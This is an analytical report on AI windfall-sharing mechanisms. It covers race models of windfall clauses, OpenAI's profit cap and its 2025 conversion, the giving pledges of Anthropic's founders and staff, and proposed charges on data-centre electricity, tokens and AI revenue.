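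A pledge also changes behaviour only if competitors expect the winner to pay. If every firm in the first example thinks there is a 50% chance the winner will pay, a 50% pledge works like a 25% one. The leader's safety is then 0.45 instead of 0.6, so weak enforcement makes development less safe long before any money is due.

The largest omission in Bova and colleagues' model is the cost of building AI. Firms in the model race whatever the size of the prize, so even a 100% pledge can't drive away investors, whereas in practice a pledge of three-quarters of the prize could. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add that firms may delay too long because they hope to learn from a rival's experiments. A pledge that makes second place more attractive could make firms more inclined to wait.

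There is some evidence that competitive pressure affects people the way these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices reflected their opponent's choices and a fear of falling behind, not just a taste for risk. But nobody has measured e or e_wc for an actual AI company, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't yet use the model to decide what percentage to pledge.

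### Could a clause make the race worse?

The forum writer Larks argued in March 2023 that a windfall clause could make developers compete harder. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company and the clause takes half of its profits. The executive's share falls from 10% of the profits to 5%, but if management chooses the causes, the executive also directs the pledged half. For someone with strong political views, that could make winning more attractive. Losing would also be worse, because rival executives who own shares in the winner would receive less, and the winner could spend trillions on causes they oppose.

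Ben West, a commenter on *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, replied that under the 2020 report's proposal, the money would go into a trust outside the company's control. Larks answered that no signatory seemed to have set up a legally binding trust, and that managers would have a lot of influence over the design of any such trust. Another commenter, Misha Yagudin, asked whether board supervision would help. Larks doubted it, since many technology founders have extra votes or boards full of friends.

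Bova and colleagues' formulas can represent this dispute by letting the winner and loser value donations differently. In the first example, both valued a donated dollar at 60 cents. Suppose instead that the winner chooses the causes and values a donated dollar at a full dollar, while the loser values it at nothing. A 50% pledge then lowers the leader's safety from 0.375 to 0.33. With enmity of 0.8, the clause makes the race safer only if the loser values the donations more than a fifth as much as the winner does.

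Larks's objection is right about a fund the winner controls, but it doesn't apply to one whose causes all the competitors value about equally. Larks proposes fixing the beneficiaries in advance, and says the incentive to race would fall significantly if all firms chose the same ones. One option is equal cash payments to everyone in the world, though Larks expects these to be hard to carry out. Anthropic's planned fund would sit inside the company and has no settled beneficiaries, so rivals have little reason to find it reassuring.

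## OpenAI's profit cap and the founders' pledges at Anthropic

OpenAI adopted a promise to share its gains in 2019 and replaced it in 2025. It had started in 2015 as a nonprofit, but it needed billions of dollars for computing power, so it set up a company that could take investors' money while limiting their returns. OpenAI (2019) capped returns for the first round of investors at 100 times their investment. Anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company.

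### What the cap would have paid

In terms of the payment formula, the base was all the money the company would ever pay its investors and staff, the trigger was the sum of their caps, and the rate was 100%. TechCrunch noted at the time that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the nonprofit received anything from it.

Suppose investors put $1 billion into a company with a cap of 100, and the company eventually pays out everything it is worth.

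| Value of the company | Investors receive | Nonprofit receives | Nonprofit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 billion | 0 | 0% |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | 0 | 0% |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $900 billion | 90% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $9.9 trillion | 99% |

OpenAI's profit cap gives the public nothing when the company has multiplied its investors' money by 50, but nearly all of the profit if it takes over a large part of the economy. By comparison, the top bracket of the 2020 windfall clause takes only half of each extra dollar of profit.

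The cap cost the first investors little, because few investments ever return 100 times the money put in. Doing so in ten years takes a return of 58% a year. TechCrunch reported in 2019 that some people therefore worried OpenAI would turn out no different from other AI start-ups. OpenAI had already said that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. Both views were reasonable, because the cap promised almost nothing if OpenAI became an ordinary success but an enormous amount if it built transformative AI.

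OpenAI also tried to keep people with money at stake from loosening the arrangement. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial interest in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. But OpenAI warned in the same announcement that it might update its "implementation as the world changes".

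### How the cap changed

The 100x cap applied only to the first round of investment. Microsoft, which became OpenAI's largest investor, was not part of that round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. OpenAI negotiated these one by one. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was by then in single digits. A lower cap is better for the public because the nonprofit starts to collect sooner.

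The Economist reported in 2023 that a later change to OpenAI's profit cap would raise it by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 becomes 619 after ten years and more than 3,800 after twenty. An investment that is below its cap in 2025 and then grows by 20% a year would never reach it.

By 2025 the lower caps were close to limiting investors' returns. Suppose an investor whose return was capped at nine times their investment had bought in when OpenAI was worth $50 billion. Ignoring the 20% rule and any new shares, they would reach the cap when OpenAI was worth $450 billion, and it was worth about $500 billion that October. The promise had cost investors almost nothing in 2019 but had become expensive for them, and OpenAI still needed their money.

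New investors could make removing the profit cap a condition of their investment. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that $22.5 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing its restructuring. The deadline was the end of the year, and according to Sherwood News, missing it could also have ended the partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft also had terms to renegotiate. It had invested more than $13 billion and, according to The Decoder, reportedly had a claim to roughly 49% of OpenAI's profits.

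### The exchange of 2025

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares that have no limit on returns. The company became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it. Microsoft received about 27% (Fortune, 2025), and staff and other investors hold the rest.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI described the extra shares as significant but did not announce their number.

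OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where its nonprofit was incorporated, and California, where it was based. Under American law, a charity holds its assets for its public purpose, and a state's attorney general enforces that purpose because members of the public usually can't sue. Talks with both offices had already helped end an earlier plan for the nonprofit to give up control.

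Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection to the final version, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding. Their conditions mostly concern safety and control. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, its safety committee can halt a model's release, and the directors must set aside shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. None of the conditions restores the nonprofit's right to returns above the caps.

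### What the nonprofit gained and lost

OpenAI never published the full terms of its caps, so this comparison assumes that the caps of all investors and staff added up to $250 billion, roughly the total implied by a 2023 Fortune report on the terms. If they rose by 20% a year, they would reach about $1.55 trillion after ten years. The table compares the nonprofit's claims at that point. It leaves out the warrant, which could not yet have taken effect, and assumes that OpenAI issues no new shares.

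| Value of OpenAI | Old claim, fixed caps | Old claim, caps rising 20% a year | New claim, 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion (modest) | 0 | 0 | $52 billion |
| $2 trillion (large) | $1.75 trillion | $0.45 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $20 trillion (extreme) | $19.75 trillion | $18.45 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

After the restructuring, the Foundation does better than before if OpenAI disappoints, and far worse if OpenAI becomes as valuable as the cap's designers imagined. If OpenAI is worth $2 trillion, whether the Foundation does better or worse depends on whether the 20% rule applied to every investor. If it did, the rule change had already removed most of the nonprofit's claim on a large but less extreme success two years before the restructuring.

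At very high valuations, the warrant can't close the gap between the Foundation's stake and its old claim. To match the old claim on a $20 trillion company, the Foundation would need to own 92% of it. OpenAI's tax filing values the warrant at a small part of the Foundation's wealth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes The New York Times' report that the filing valued the shares at $140.2 billion and the rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025.

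OpenAI gave simplicity and competition as its reasons for the exchange. Altman told staff in May 2025 that the capped structure had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate, but not with many strong competitors. Competition does make a $20 trillion OpenAI less likely, but if that outcome is very unlikely, investors give up little by leaving a high cap in place. Competition is therefore a better argument against the single-digit caps than against caps in general.

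The other reason was money, for both the company and the charity. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the chair of OpenAI's board wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for roughly what this report calls transformative AI. Shares have an advantage over the cap because the Foundation can sell them or borrow against them while workers are losing their jobs, whereas the old claim might have paid nothing until long afterwards. Huang and Manning also complain that the windfall clause might pay out too late.

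Critics thought the nonprofit gave up far too much. In the April 2025 open letter *Not For Private Gain*, former OpenAI employees and a group of academics urged both attorneys general to block the earlier plan. After the final deal, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called it potentially the largest theft in human history and estimated the nonprofit's loss at hundreds of billions of dollars. "Theft" is a strong word for an exchange that the nonprofit's own board approved and both attorneys general reviewed, but the estimate is plausible. With fixed caps of $250 billion, the nonprofit's old claim was worth more than its new one once OpenAI's value passed about $340 billion.

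On the figures for rising caps, if OpenAI ends up worth either $200 billion or $20 trillion, the Foundation loses on average from the exchange when the chance of $20 trillion is above about 0.4%. OpenAI could argue that the cap was preventing success because investors wouldn't pay for the necessary data centres. That would justify the exchange only if removing the cap made the $20 trillion outcome about three and a half times as likely.

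OpenAI might also have raised the money without lifting the caps on its earlier investors' profits. If it had instead sold new investors uncapped shares in 15% of the company, then at a value of $20 trillion they would receive $3 trillion and the nonprofit about $15.5 trillion, roughly three times what its 26% is worth. Such a company would have been harder to list on a stock exchange, and new investors may have refused to invest alongside a nonprofit with such a large claim. But SoftBank's condition shows only that OpenAI had to change something to get the money, not that the nonprofit had to give up this much.

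### The Foundation in late 2026

The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets, and it has probably become richer since the tax filing. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion (Fortune, 2026), a 26% stake would be worth $221 billion, but the Foundation's holding must be somewhat smaller because new investors have received new shares.

Little of this money has reached anyone yet. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants in the eight months to early December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026). That $1 billion is 0.6% of its assets. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so this rule does not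 apply to it, but 5% of its assets would be more than $8 billion.

The Foundation's wealth is also hard to spend while OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026. It had not decided when to hold the offering, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Its separate plans to give shares to the public were still unsettled in October.

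### The pledges at Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders promised to give away 80% of their own shares, but the company never capped its investors' profits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, discussed the pledge in a January 2026 essay, where he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Fortune (2026) put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion that month, which made the combined pledge worth about $21 billion.

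The founders each hold about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Together they hold 1.69 billion shares, 80% of which were worth $112 billion at the $83 a share that investors paid in the November 2026 offering. That value fell by several billion dollars in a single day that month when the share price dropped.

The founders' pledges are not binding, and Anthropic describes them in the filing for its share offering as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, a phrase that Canelakes (2026) examines in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The founders have not settled when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that gifts to a private foundation or a donor-advised fund would count toward the pledge. A donor-advised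 fund is an account at a charity whose donor recommends where the money goes, and it has no yearly minimum payout. A founder could therefore fulfill the whole pledge and leave the money in such a fund for decades before any of it reaches a working charity.

Past pledges give some reason for doubt. Signatories of the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, promise to give away at least half of their wealth. The Institute for Policy Studies calculated in 2025 that, of the original signatories who had died, only 36% had done so. The historian Benjamin Soskis expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones but finds that few technology executives have ever "managed to empty the safe" (cited in Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

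Anthropic's founders have one less reason than most founders to keep their shares, because giving away 80% of them would take away almost none of their power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company that the founders own together has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A founder stays a member of that company by keeping just 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the offering.

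About half of Anthropic's staff have also pledged shares, and their promises may be firmer. Anthropic matches pledges from longer-serving employees three to one and those from newer employees one to one. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that staff had pledged $23 billion and that Anthropic would add $53 billion in matching shares, at a share price of $95. Once an employee transfers shares to a donor-advised fund, the gift is final under American tax law. Other shareholders bear the cost of the match. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) finds that Anthropic recorded $541 million for the match in 2025, about 4% of operating expenses.

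The table shows the value of these promises and the company's new Public Benefit Fund at the offering price and at $120. Fortune reported that the shares were about 45% above the offering price on 4 December, which is close to $120. The staff figures use TechCrunch's estimate.

| Promise | Shares | Value at $83 | Value at $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 1.35 billion | $112 billion | $162 billion |
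| Staff pledges | about 240 million | $20 billion | $29 billion |
| Company's match | about 560 million | $46 billion | $67 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | $102 billion |
| Total | about 3 billion | $249 billion | $360 billion |

Anthropic puts the total at roughly 20% of its shares. These are one-off sums, while lost wages recur every year. If the recipients invested all $249 billion and spent a 5% return, they would have about $12 billion a year. That is a little under half of the $28 billion in yearly pay that Edlich and Slok think AI has already cost American workers. The pledges don't direct any money to those workers, and donors close to Anthropic have tended to favour global health, animal welfare and AI safety.

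Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs, though a portion could become available around May.

### Who can cancel the promise

A founder at Anthropic can cancel a pledge without anyone's consent and without giving a reason. The only deterrent is harm to the founder's reputation, which may be considerable because the founders made their pledges so publicly. Displaced workers have no way to enforce the pledges.

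Anthropic has already moved the shares into the Public Benefit Fund, which makes it look more solid, but the fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic. Under terms quoted by Token Runner, Anthropic's board decides what the fund distributes until the board approves a governance structure, and the shares may be donated or "otherwise sold". Anthropic doesn't count the shares as outstanding in its accounts while the subsidiary holds them, which makes sense because it hasn't yet given them to anyone else.

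Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects most of that board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can still overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders, who are major shareholders, and the company's staff would then have the final say over the fund.

OpenAI's cap was much harder to undo than either of these, because it was written into contracts, a charity owned the claim to profits above the cap, and two attorneys general could object. It was still undone, because the investors wanted to be released from it and the nonprofit's board had reason to agree. The value of everything the nonprofit owned depended on the company raising more money, and nearly the same people sat on the boards of the nonprofit and the company. The attorneys general protected the charity's mission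 and control, and accepted a valuable stake for it in place of an uncertain claim. The people who stood to gain from the cap if profits became extremely large, including the call-centre worker in Manila, had no vote.

A windfall clause could fail in the same way without anyone breaking it. The parties to a contract can usually agree to change it, so a company short of money could ask the distributor to accept a smaller, earlier payment instead. The distributor might well agree if refusing would put the company at risk. O'Keefe and colleagues worry mostly about a company escaping its promise against the distributor's will, but in OpenAI's case the holder of the claim consented.

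One protection is to give the assets away before they become valuable. Pollard reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025, well before the share offering. They can't take it back, whatever the shares are now worth. A company that wants to keep its shares could choose a distributor that shares none of its directors, and require a court's approval for any change that reduces what the public receives when gains are largest. These restrictions would make it harder to raise money in an emergency, and investors would presumably ask for a better price at the start.

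## Charges on computing power, electricity and tokens

A government can charge for the use of AI even if founders break their pledges or companies make no profit. As Ramzanali notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. They would also owe nothing under a windfall clause, but they would owe a charge on electricity, tokens or revenue from the day it took effect.

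Such charges, however, do not depend on a company's costs. If a company sells $100 billion of AI services a year and earns $40 billion in profit, a charge of 3% of revenue takes 7.5% of the profit. If the profit is only $10 billion, the same charge takes 30% of it. If the company is losing money, its investors or customers have to pay the $3 billion.

### What can be metered

Korinek and Lockwood separate charges on a stock from charges on a flow. Chips are a stock, so their owner pays the charge whether or not they are running. Chip-hours, electricity, tokens and revenue are flows, so the charge depends on how much the company uses or sells.

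These bases respond very differently to better technology. Suppose an AI company charges $1 to review a contract, and a tax adds 1 cent. Then new chips do twice as many calculations per hour and per unit of electricity, and a new model needs half as many calculations to produce the same tokens. The job now takes a quarter of the chip time and electricity. If the price falls in line with costs, it drops to 25 cents.

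| Charge set per | Who pays | How a tax office measures it | Tax on the job afterwards | Share of the new price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owned, or hour of chip use | Owner of the chips | Inventory or usage logs | 0.25 cents | 1% |
| Calculation | Company running the data centre | Usage logs | 0.5 cents | 2% |
| Kilowatt-hour | Company running the data centre | The utility's meter | 0.25 cents | 1% |
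| Token | AI company | Billing records | 1 cent | 4% |
| Dollar of revenue | AI company | Accounts | 0.25 cents | 1% |

The token charge stays the same for each job, so it becomes a larger share of the price as the price falls. The electricity charge matches the revenue charge only because the price fell as fast as the costs. If the company had little competition and kept its price at $1, the electricity charge would still fall to a quarter of a cent, while a 1% revenue charge would collect a full cent. Only the revenue charge therefore collects some of the rent that a powerful AI company earns.

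### Electricity

The Intelligence Dividend, Valenti's plan for a citizens' fund, includes a fee of $2 to $5 per megawatt-hour on data centres above 25 megawatts whose main equipment is AI chips. The threshold applies to a company's combined sites, so a company can't avoid the fee by building many centres of 24.9 megawatts.

Valenti's example is the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. At full size it would use nine to ten million megawatt-hours a year and owe $18 million to $20 million at the lower rate, or about 4% of its electricity bill. The company that runs the campus would pay the charge and pass the cost to Oracle, which leases the site, and Oracle would pass it to OpenAI, which rents the computing power. Valenti prefers the electricity meter to any company's billing system because the electricity supply stays in place when tenants change.

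Valenti gives the cost as both 0.2 cents and 0.5 cents per chip-hour. The lower figure fits a single chip drawing about one kilowatt. The higher one fits the whole campus, which has 400,000 chips and draws about three kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. Both are tiny compared with the cost of renting the chip.

A bill proposed by Representative Andrea Salinas would charge a higher rate of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, or $10 per megawatt-hour, at data centres above one megawatt. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas expects the charge to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 million megawatt-hours of taxable electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used the same amount in 2023, so the projection probably leaves out several years of construction. The laboratory expected use to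 reach 325 million to 580 million megawatt-hours by 2028, which would raise $3.3 billion to $5.8 billion under the bill.

Senator Ron Wyden would instead charge data-centre operators a share of their gross receipts and remove several of their tax breaks. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) announces the draft without giving a rate.

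### Tokens and revenue

The investor Mark Cuban wants commercial AI companies to pay a little under 50 cents per million tokens. Shark Tank Blog's *Mark Cuban Wants to Tax Every AI Token* reports his estimate that this would raise about $10 billion a year at first. The estimate is plausible, since *Taxing the Machine*, by the Substack writer ranbeer, puts the market at around 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month in late 2025, and 50 cents per million on that amount would raise $9 billion a year. The United States could tax only part of this worldwide market, but the market has probably grown since then.

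Rates per token are easy to get badly wrong. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed a modest fee that The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) describes as a fraction of a cent per token. That description fits Cuban's rate, which is one twenty-thousandth of a cent per token, but it also fits a tenth of a cent, which is 2,000 times higher. A tenth of a cent per token is $1,000 per million tokens, and on late-2025 usage it would come to $18 trillion a year, more than half of US GDP.

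A percentage is harder to misjudge. Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that the government could take 3% of the revenue from model use and have it "redistributed in some way". In *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes him calling this a reasonable solution, though not one in his economic interest. People often call it a token tax, but it would be charged on revenue. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, governments could pay for income support through "taxes on relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. His section on tax gives no rate and doesn't mention tokens.

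Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes adding a 10% charge to token bills, roughly the rate employers pay in payroll taxes, and reserving the money for displaced workers.

Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, introduced in August 2026, combines the two approaches. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* sets out the formula:

tax = the larger of 2% × market value of tokens processed, and 3% × revenue from AI services

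The revenue part also covers certain dealings with affiliated companies. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* post, Casar said taxing the higher amount stops companies from gaming the system by redefining a token. Taxing the higher amount could also reach AI that companies give away. Suppose a company processes tokens worth $10 billion, mostly for users who pay nothing, and earns $4 billion from the rest. The revenue part comes to $120 million and the token part to $200 million, so the company owes $200 million. When a company sells everything at market value, the revenue part is always larger.

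Both of Casar's rates rise if unemployment goes above 5%, on a measure that includes people who have given up looking for work. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as childcare and construction. Linking the rates to unemployment makes the promise larger when workers need it more, but an ordinary recession would also raise the tax, even if AI had nothing to do with it. If AI lowered wages without raising unemployment, as Edlich and Slok think it already has, the rates wouldn't rise.

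AI revenue is growing too fast for any total to stay accurate for long, so the table gives the yield per $100 billion of yearly revenue.

| Proposal | Base | Yearly yield |
|---|---|---|
| Valenti, $2–5 per megawatt-hour | All US data centres in 2023 | $0.35–0.88 billion |
| Valenti, same rates | World, by 2030 (his estimate) | $1–5 billion |
| Salinas, $10 per megawatt-hour | All US data centres in 2023 | $1.76 billion |
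| Cuban, 50 cents per million tokens | World token use in late 2025 | $9 billion |
| Amodei, 3% of revenue | Each $100 billion of AI revenue | $3 billion |
| Casar, lowest rates | Each $100 billion of AI revenue | $3 billion or more |
| Weinberg, 10% of token bills | Each $100 billion of token bills | $10 billion |

The figure in the first row is too high for 2023 because many of those data centres had few AI chips. Valenti calls the revenue from the electricity fee "a rounding error" and expects the fee mainly to establish the fund.

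A 3% charge would need about $930 billion of AI revenue to cover the $28 billion a year in lost pay that Edlich and Slok estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic might together earn that much. The charge would raise $22 billion to $84 billion a year if they earned the revenue that Peterson calculates would justify their spring 2026 valuations. Replacing one percentage point of the US labour share, worth about $230 billion a year, would take $7.7 trillion of revenue at the same rate.

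Existing tax breaks are large by comparison. Ramzanali cites a calculation that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, though not all of this was for AI.

### Checking the count

The most detailed plan for collecting a token charge comes from Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*. The AI company would pay a percentage of what it bills its customers for tokens, so a 10% rate on a $1 bill would come to 10 cents. The cloud companies that run the models would check the amounts in up to three stages:

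1. The cloud company compares the reported tokens with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway has used standard prices in a similar way to tax oil.
3. If that fails too, outside auditors inspect how the model generated its output.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only the third stage would work today. An AI company can divide the same text into tokens in several valid ways, secretly run a cheaper model than the one it bills for, or generate reasoning that neither the customer nor the auditor sees. Inspecting the model would reveal all this but also expose trade secrets. The plan works best when the cloud company is independent, but Google and Microsoft both run clouds and sell AI models, so they would be checking their own reports.

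The charge is a percentage of the bill, so counting tokens matters less than the plan suggests. A 10% charge on a $1,000 bill is $100 however many tokens the customer received, and tax offices already know how to audit sales. They would need token counts mainly for bundles. If a company sells office software with an AI assistant for $30 a month, somebody has to decide how much of the $30 pays for the AI.

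Businesses that run freely downloadable models on their own chips are harder to charge because they have no token bill. Irwin and colleagues suggest registering advanced chips internationally and building monitoring into the hardware. Cuban would exempt these businesses, which gives any large customer an easy way to avoid the tax. Casar's bill would charge them only if they use the model to reduce workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). That would be difficult to prove, since the companies that adopted Copilot hired fewer people but didn't dismiss more. An electricity fee would cover such a business without this monitoring or proof if its data centre were large enough.

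### Final use and business use

Korinek and Lockwood mainly advise taxing AI that people buy for their own use, not AI that businesses use to make something else. A charge on final use works like any other consumption tax, but a charge on business use makes production less efficient. They rely on a 1971 result by economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that a government with other good taxes available should tax what people consume and leave production untaxed.

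Suppose a business can have a job done by AI for $95 or by a person for $100. A 10% charge raises the price of AI to $104.50, so the business hires the person. The job now costs $5 more than it needed to, and the government collects nothing because the business didn't use the AI.

Charges on business use can also add up along a supply chain. Suppose an AI company sells $100 of tokens to a software company, which uses them to provide a $200 AI service to a hospital. A 3% charge on AI revenue would be $3 on the first sale and $6 on the second, or 4.5% of the final price in total. A company that produced the tokens and provided the service itself would pay only the $6, so the charge favours large companies that do everything in-house.

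Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, first objects that a charge on computing power would make uses such as drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection more expensive. He thinks a subsidy might even be justified, since computing also benefits people who don't pay for it, but he doubts that anyone knows enough to design one.

The example changes if it includes the taxes that employers already pay. If $7 of the person's $100 is payroll tax, the work itself costs $93, less than the AI. The business was choosing the AI because of the tax, and the charge on AI corrects that. Albrecht recognises the imbalance, citing the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, but he would fix it directly before taxing machines. Lower payroll taxes would do that without affecting AI that replaces nobody, but they would cost the government a lot of revenue, while a charge on AI would raise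 some.

The task model also supports a small charge, because it would mostly stop "so-so" automation that is only slightly cheaper than a person, and the economy would lose little. Korinek and Lockwood accept a version of this argument. If redistributing money is costly, taxing technology that replaces workers can encourage companies to develop technology that helps workers instead. The effect disappears once AI has made most labour nearly worthless, because little valuable labour is then left to help.

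Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* finds that some supporters of a compute tax want to slow automation and others want revenue. It rejects both cases, arguing that slower adoption would cost more than it saved and that nobody knows yet what an economy run by AI would look like. The two aims also conflict, because a charge raises a lot of money only if businesses keep using AI, which leaves most of the automation in place. People who want to slow automation therefore need a different charge from people who want revenue.

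Irwin and colleagues follow Korinek and Lockwood in exempting sales to businesses. Albrecht replies that this leaves an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI services, which nobody should call a compute tax. The exemption would also shrink the tax base, since a company that replaced its call centre with AI agents would pay nothing. If consumers accounted for a quarter of AI revenue, a 3% charge would raise $750 million, rather than $3 billion, for each $100 billion of that revenue.

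In a country with a value-added tax, that company's customers would still pay tax on whatever it sold them. The United States has no federal value-added tax, so exempting businesses there would leave much of the gain from AI untaxed unless the government also taxed consumption more broadly, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend. The Tax Foundation, a research group that favours broad taxes, made a similar case in Fortune (2026). Early American governments taxed imports and spirits because money was easy to collect at ports and distilleries, and they moved to broader taxes as soon as they could administer them.

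### Moving abroad

Albrecht expects a tax on American computing power to push the training of AI models to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever else electricity prices and taxes are low. Valenti replies that existing data centres can't move, and that a fee of $2 per megawatt-hour is twenty to fifty times smaller than the usual differences in electricity prices between possible sites. This is a good defence of the fee but, as Valenti admits, only if the fee stays very small. Salinas's rate of $10 is only four to ten times smaller than those differences.

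The economist David Friedman raises a related objection to token charges in his reply to Cuban, which The AI Daily Brief summarises. He argues that a tax on American AI companies works as a subsidy for foreign ones, because American customers would send their requests abroad. But a tax can depend on the customer's location instead of the seller's. The European Union already makes foreign companies collect value-added tax on digital services they sell to Europeans. Under a rule like that, an American customer would pay the same charge on a Canadian model as on a Californian one. Some small foreign sellers would ignore the rule, but large ones usually want to keep access to the market.

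Irwin and colleagues think that taxing AI where people use it would also help poorer countries, which have few AI companies to tax. The United States could object, as it did when it threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, so they suggest that groups of countries act together. Their argument works for AI services that people in the Philippines buy, but not for AI that replaces Filipino workers serving American customers. If a bank in New York replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, it pays for the tokens in New York. Any tax on them would go to the United States, and under the business exemption there would be no tax.

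A charge on chips or data centres may also fall on workers. If investors can put their money elsewhere, they build fewer data centres until the after-tax return is as high as before. AI becomes scarcer and more expensive, and workers who would have been more productive with it earn less. Albrecht argues that AI makes this problem worse because computing capital is so mobile.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think that advanced AI and robotics will overturn the usual case against taxing capital. According to a column quoted on TaxProf Blog, Albrecht's view is correct only until robots have completely taken over. The two sides therefore disagree partly about timing, and Korinek and Lockwood's analysis also depends on timing.

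### When AI systems absorb the output

Today, people eventually consume most of what the economy produces, so a consumption tax can reach it. Korinek and Lockwood consider a later stage in which AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, reinvest most output in data centres and robots. Taxes on wages and consumption would then miss most of the economy. Taxing AI capital, including its normal return, would become the main way for everyone else to share in the gain.

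They work out the best rate with a model in which an AI system owns all the capital and people live on the tax it pays. The government has to decide how much to take now and how much to leave to grow, like the owner of a forest deciding how many trees to cut. In the simplest version, the answer is:

tax rate = 1 − β

Here β is how much people value next year's well-being compared with this year's. If β is 0.96, the best tax rate is 4% a year.

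Suppose AI capital worth $100 trillion grows by 20% to $120 trillion. A 4% tax pays people $4.8 trillion and leaves $115.2 trillion to grow further. An 11% tax pays $13.2 trillion in the first year but leaves only $106.8 trillion. After about thirteen years, the 4% tax pays more each year than the 11% one because more capital is left to tax. The better rate depends on how willing people are to wait. If they are less willing than the simple version of Korinek and Lockwood's formula assumes, the formula gives about 11% for an economy growing this fast.

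A compute tax would do harm if it came too early, while investment in AI still makes human workers more productive and people still consume most of the output. One exception is a tax on the economic rent of a chip maker with market power, which need not reduce investment, unlike a tax on the companies that buy its chips. Albrecht quotes Korinek as expecting a compute tax now to "raise a little bit of money" without much effect.

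### A fixed charge or a share of revenue

Friedman's other objections concern charges per token. A million tokens might be spam or a valuable legal analysis. AI companies also divide text into tokens differently. The same content takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and ten to fifteen times as many in some less common languages. Token prices have also fallen about 200-fold a year for two years, though Valenti puts the fall at about tenfold a year for a given level of ability.

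Even the slower fall would soon make a fixed charge large relative to the price of tokens. Cuban's 50 cents adds 5% to the price of a model that costs $10 per million tokens. If the price falls to $1, the charge adds 50%, and if it falls to 10 cents, the charge adds 500%. Customers would then have a strong reason to run their own models. The AI Daily Brief reported in May 2026 that token prices were rising, presumably because customers were moving to more capable models, but a fixed charge would still raise the price of cheap models by a larger percentage.

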